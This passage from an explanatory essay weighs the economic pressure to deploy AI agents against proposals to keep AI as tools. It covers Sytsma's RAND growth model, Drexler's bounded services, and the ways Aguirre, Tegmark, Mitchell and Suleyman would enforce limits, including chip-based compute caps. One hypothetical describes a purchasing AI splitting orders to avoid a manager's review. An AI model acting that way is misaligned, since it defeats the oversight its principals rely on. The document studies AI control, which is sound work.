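Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the risk that one fault could disable a whole fleet might slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the commercial pressure to adopt them would remain.

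### An estimate for a whole economy

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tries to measure how much an economy would lose by keeping AI as a tool. It compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can do any worker's job, and companies can add AI workers by buying more computers. Annual output Y is

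Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωM))^0.65

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, M is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many people's work each agent does. Research raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while in Agent World, agents also do research by themselves.

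Nobody knows most of the numbers that describe future agents, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045.

| | No further AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

The average gap between the two worlds is 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median is 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points, when agents were inefficient and had little computing power.

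The report gives several figures for how much larger Agent World's economy is by 2045: three times, 3.55 times, 3.6 times and "nearly four times". All are well above the typical result. An economy that grows at 4.6% a year for twenty years ends up 1.65 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%, and growth of 5.8% raises that ratio only to 2.1. The average ratio is higher because Agent World finishes several orders of magnitude ahead in a few runs.

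Much of the gap follows from the assumptions. Tool World can't grow much faster than its population and stock of ideas allow, so Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage unsurprising. In the model, tools also raise output only through research. If every accountant did twice as much work with an AI assistant, Tool World's output would not change. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across a range of tasks. If every worker in Tool World gained that much and capital stayed the same, the second factor in the equation would raise output by 9% to 36%. That is a substantial part of the typical 65% gap, although people in Agent World would have these tools too.

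Sytsma generously assumes that each agent is at least as productive as a person and can replace one perfectly, that agents are safe, and that their arrival causes no unemployment crisis or political backlash. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits and notes that, in studies of current AI, people and machines mostly complement each other. If that continued, the number of people would limit Agent World too.

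Sytsma also calculates how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth to make up for its lower output. The answer is between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's annual output in 2025, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. The higher figure is for a planner who dislikes it only mildly, and who would need Tool World's output to be 23% higher before the two worlds were equally good. This planner values output by its square root. A probability p that Agent World loses all its output from the start would therefore cancel its advantage if

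(1 − p) × √1.23 = 1,

which gives a p of about 10%. That happens to match Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of losing control of advanced AI, and it counts only lost output, not deaths. A more cautious planner would accept less risk.

By this calculation, the economy as a whole could reasonably hold back from using agents, even on assumptions that favour them. But companies make this choice separately. A company that adopts agents keeps much of the profit, while a catastrophe would harm everyone, and a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. The model leaves out these incentives because it contains a single economy with no rivals.

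Another of its results seems to increase the pressure to adopt agents. Agent World gained little in the runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, and gained enormously where they made up more than 90%. Sytsma suggests that cautious, partial adoption might miss most of the benefit. However, agents came to dominate research in the runs where they were cheap and efficient, which would also have made growth faster. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a country would lose by capping agents' share of researchers.

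### Agents that finish and stop

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that general agents would not be irresistible. Customers care about which services are available and how good, reliable and expensive they are, and no single service needs every ability. He expected scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions to encourage people to build general agents with open-ended goals, but thought that commercial and military competition did not by itself require them.

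This reply is compatible with most of Gwern's argument. The traveller who would rather not drive can take a self-driving car, which is a service in Drexler's sense because its job ends at the destination. Gwern's argument is strong against Karnofsky's tool, which only displays a route, but much weaker against Drexler's services, many of which take actions themselves.

The RAND model is compatible with Drexler's reply too. Its equations don't require an agent to have goals that outlast its task, so many bounded services could supply all the AI labour in Agent World. The 3.8 points are an estimate of the loss from keeping AI in an assisting role, which is a much stricter rule than refusing to build systems with open-ended goals.

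Drexler's reply is weakest when the customer just wants money. Gwern writes that investors want "a money pump spitting cash". A customer who can name a useful product can order it from a service, but one who wants as much money as possible, and doesn't mind how, would get more from a system that keeps looking for opportunities by itself. Drexler recognised that such money-maximisers are dangerous, but they still seem likely to offer their owners compelling value.

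The products of 2025 and 2026 support Gwern's view about action and Drexler's view about tasks. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies were still holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, since an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wrote that most AI systems still left important decisions to people, though companies were already calling 2025 the "year of the agent".

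By the summer of 2026, thousands of laboratories were using Biomni, and many developers were connecting models to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Customers evidently wanted systems that could do work as well as advise on it, though it is less clear how often a person still approved each step.

These products still start with a user's request and are meant to end with a result, and some ask a person to confirm actions that are hard to undo. So the market has moved away from pure tools, but not clearly towards agents with lasting goals of their own. However, a customer can turn a bounded task into an open-ended one by rewriting the prompt, because the same model and scaffold can handle both. Drexler's argument relied partly on general agents being harder to build than services, and that obstacle has mostly gone.

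### Four proposals for a limit

If the market won't keep AI within limits, companies or governments could set them. The physicist Max Tegmark argues for controllable "tool AI" that could bring large advances in health care, climate and development without the risks of unbounded general AI. Aguirre proposes laws to keep AI in that role. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of full autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set out a policy for his own company in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which describes very capable systems that each work mainly in one field, such as medicine, with "real restrictions on autonomy".

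| Proposal | What it would rule out | How anyone would detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | AI that people cannot control | A missing or faulty mathematical proof that the system stays within its limits |
| Aguirre | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and any system above fixed limits on computing | Reports and meters for computing; audits and lawsuits for the rest |
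| Mitchell and colleagues | Systems that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance | They ask for new methods of verification but propose no enforcement scheme |
| Suleyman | Unbounded superintelligence with a high degree of autonomy | No stated test |

Aguirre's proposal, the most detailed, would allow a system to have any two of the three properties, though often under regulation. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A system that answers difficult questions on every subject is general and intelligent but passive. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous if it isn't very capable. A system with all three properties would need strong guarantees of safety and control before anyone could build it.

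Governments would also cap the computation behind any AI output at 10^27 arithmetical operations, including those used in training, and the speed of any system at 10^20 operations per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 operations or 10^18 per second. A system running at the speed cap would reach the cap on total operations in about 116 days.

Inspectors could check these limits through the chips, because only a handful of companies make the advanced ones. Each chip can hold a secret key that signs its messages, which allows several kinds of control:

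- A chip can prove roughly where it is. If it returns a signed message within a thousandth of a second, it must be within 150 kilometres, because light travels 300 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways.
- It can refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- It can stop after a licensed amount of computing until a regulator renews the licence.
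- It can help produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and computing that went into a model.

This makes the caps much easier to enforce than a rule about a model's goals. But a system's compliance with the caps shows little about whether it has agency. Sytsma uses an estimate of 10^15 operations per second for a human brain. By that estimate, a system at Aguirre's speed cap could have as much computing power as 100,000 brains. Aguirre accepts that the caps are blunt and would probably not stop general AI powerful enough to disrupt society. Their main purpose is to prevent runaway superintelligence.

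Caps on computing would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for leading models, after three years 10^27 operations would achieve what had once taken about 1.6 × 10^28, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

Metering computation also can't show whether a system is passive or autonomous, because a model can use as much computing to answer a thousand questions from chemists as to run an agent loop for a thousand steps. Aguirre acknowledges that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive, and suggests training it to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. He also recommends combining limited parts, as Drexler proposed, so that only the whole is both general and highly capable. If the whole runs without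 people, it has all three forbidden properties even though no single part does, so an inspector would have to examine the scaffold and how people use it.

Aguirre relies on liability and licences for this part of the problem. The companies behind a system with all three properties would be responsible for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence, and their executives could be personally liable. Companies could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable. A court could also order a dangerous project to stop.

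Liability could change whether a company keeps the reviewer. Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour's review of each job costs £60 and prevents one £20,000 accident in every 200 jobs, which is worth £100 per job. A company that expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage would save £25 per job in damages, less than the review costs, so it drops the review. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would save £100 and keep the reviewer, unless finishing an hour sooner was worth more than £40. Liability works for accidents that a company can survive and a court can trace. It does little to deter a gamble that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts, so Aguirre wants developers to obtain a licence before they build the most capable systems.

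An operator could check compliance with the limit that Mitchell and colleagues propose more easily than an outsider could. The operator can confine a model's code to certain files and websites and record any attempt to go further, while an outsider would need access to those records. The limit also restricts a system less when the operator sets broader constraints. A coding agent with permission to use the whole internet may never exceed them.

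Aguirre names Tegmark among the researchers who want to formally prove properties of a program before it runs, for example that a person can always shut it down. In 2025 this was possible for fairly short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre expected AI to extend what could be proved. A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, so a purchasing system that a person can provably switch off may still split an order to avoid the manager's review.

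Microsoft's limit depends on the company's own judgement. Suleyman's example of a domain-specific system is a medical orchestrator that solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. But in the same essay he promises everyone an AI companion that helps with learning and daily life and gets things done. Such a companion would work across many fields and do more than give advice.

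In September 2026, Suleyman was more specific, warning against AI that sets its own goals, earns its own money and owns its own assets, according to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026). A government could ban AI from earning money or owning assets and check compliance through bank records and property registers, but it would have no comparable record of a system's goals. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the same month that advanced AI must remain under human control, according to Compton (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*. By December, Suleyman was saying of advanced AI that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Somebody would have to decide whether a model is aligned, and a developer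 under commercial pressure has a reason to decide that it is.

Suleyman himself described a collective action problem in 2025, in which less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He called for companies and governments to coordinate. Aguirre thinks China and the United States must first each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and then make an agreement that lets each check on the other. The caps he proposes on computing suit such an agreement because inspectors can count chips and read meters. A foreign inspector would find it much harder to establish whether a permitted system waits for a person's approval before it acts, since its operator can change that setting after the inspection.
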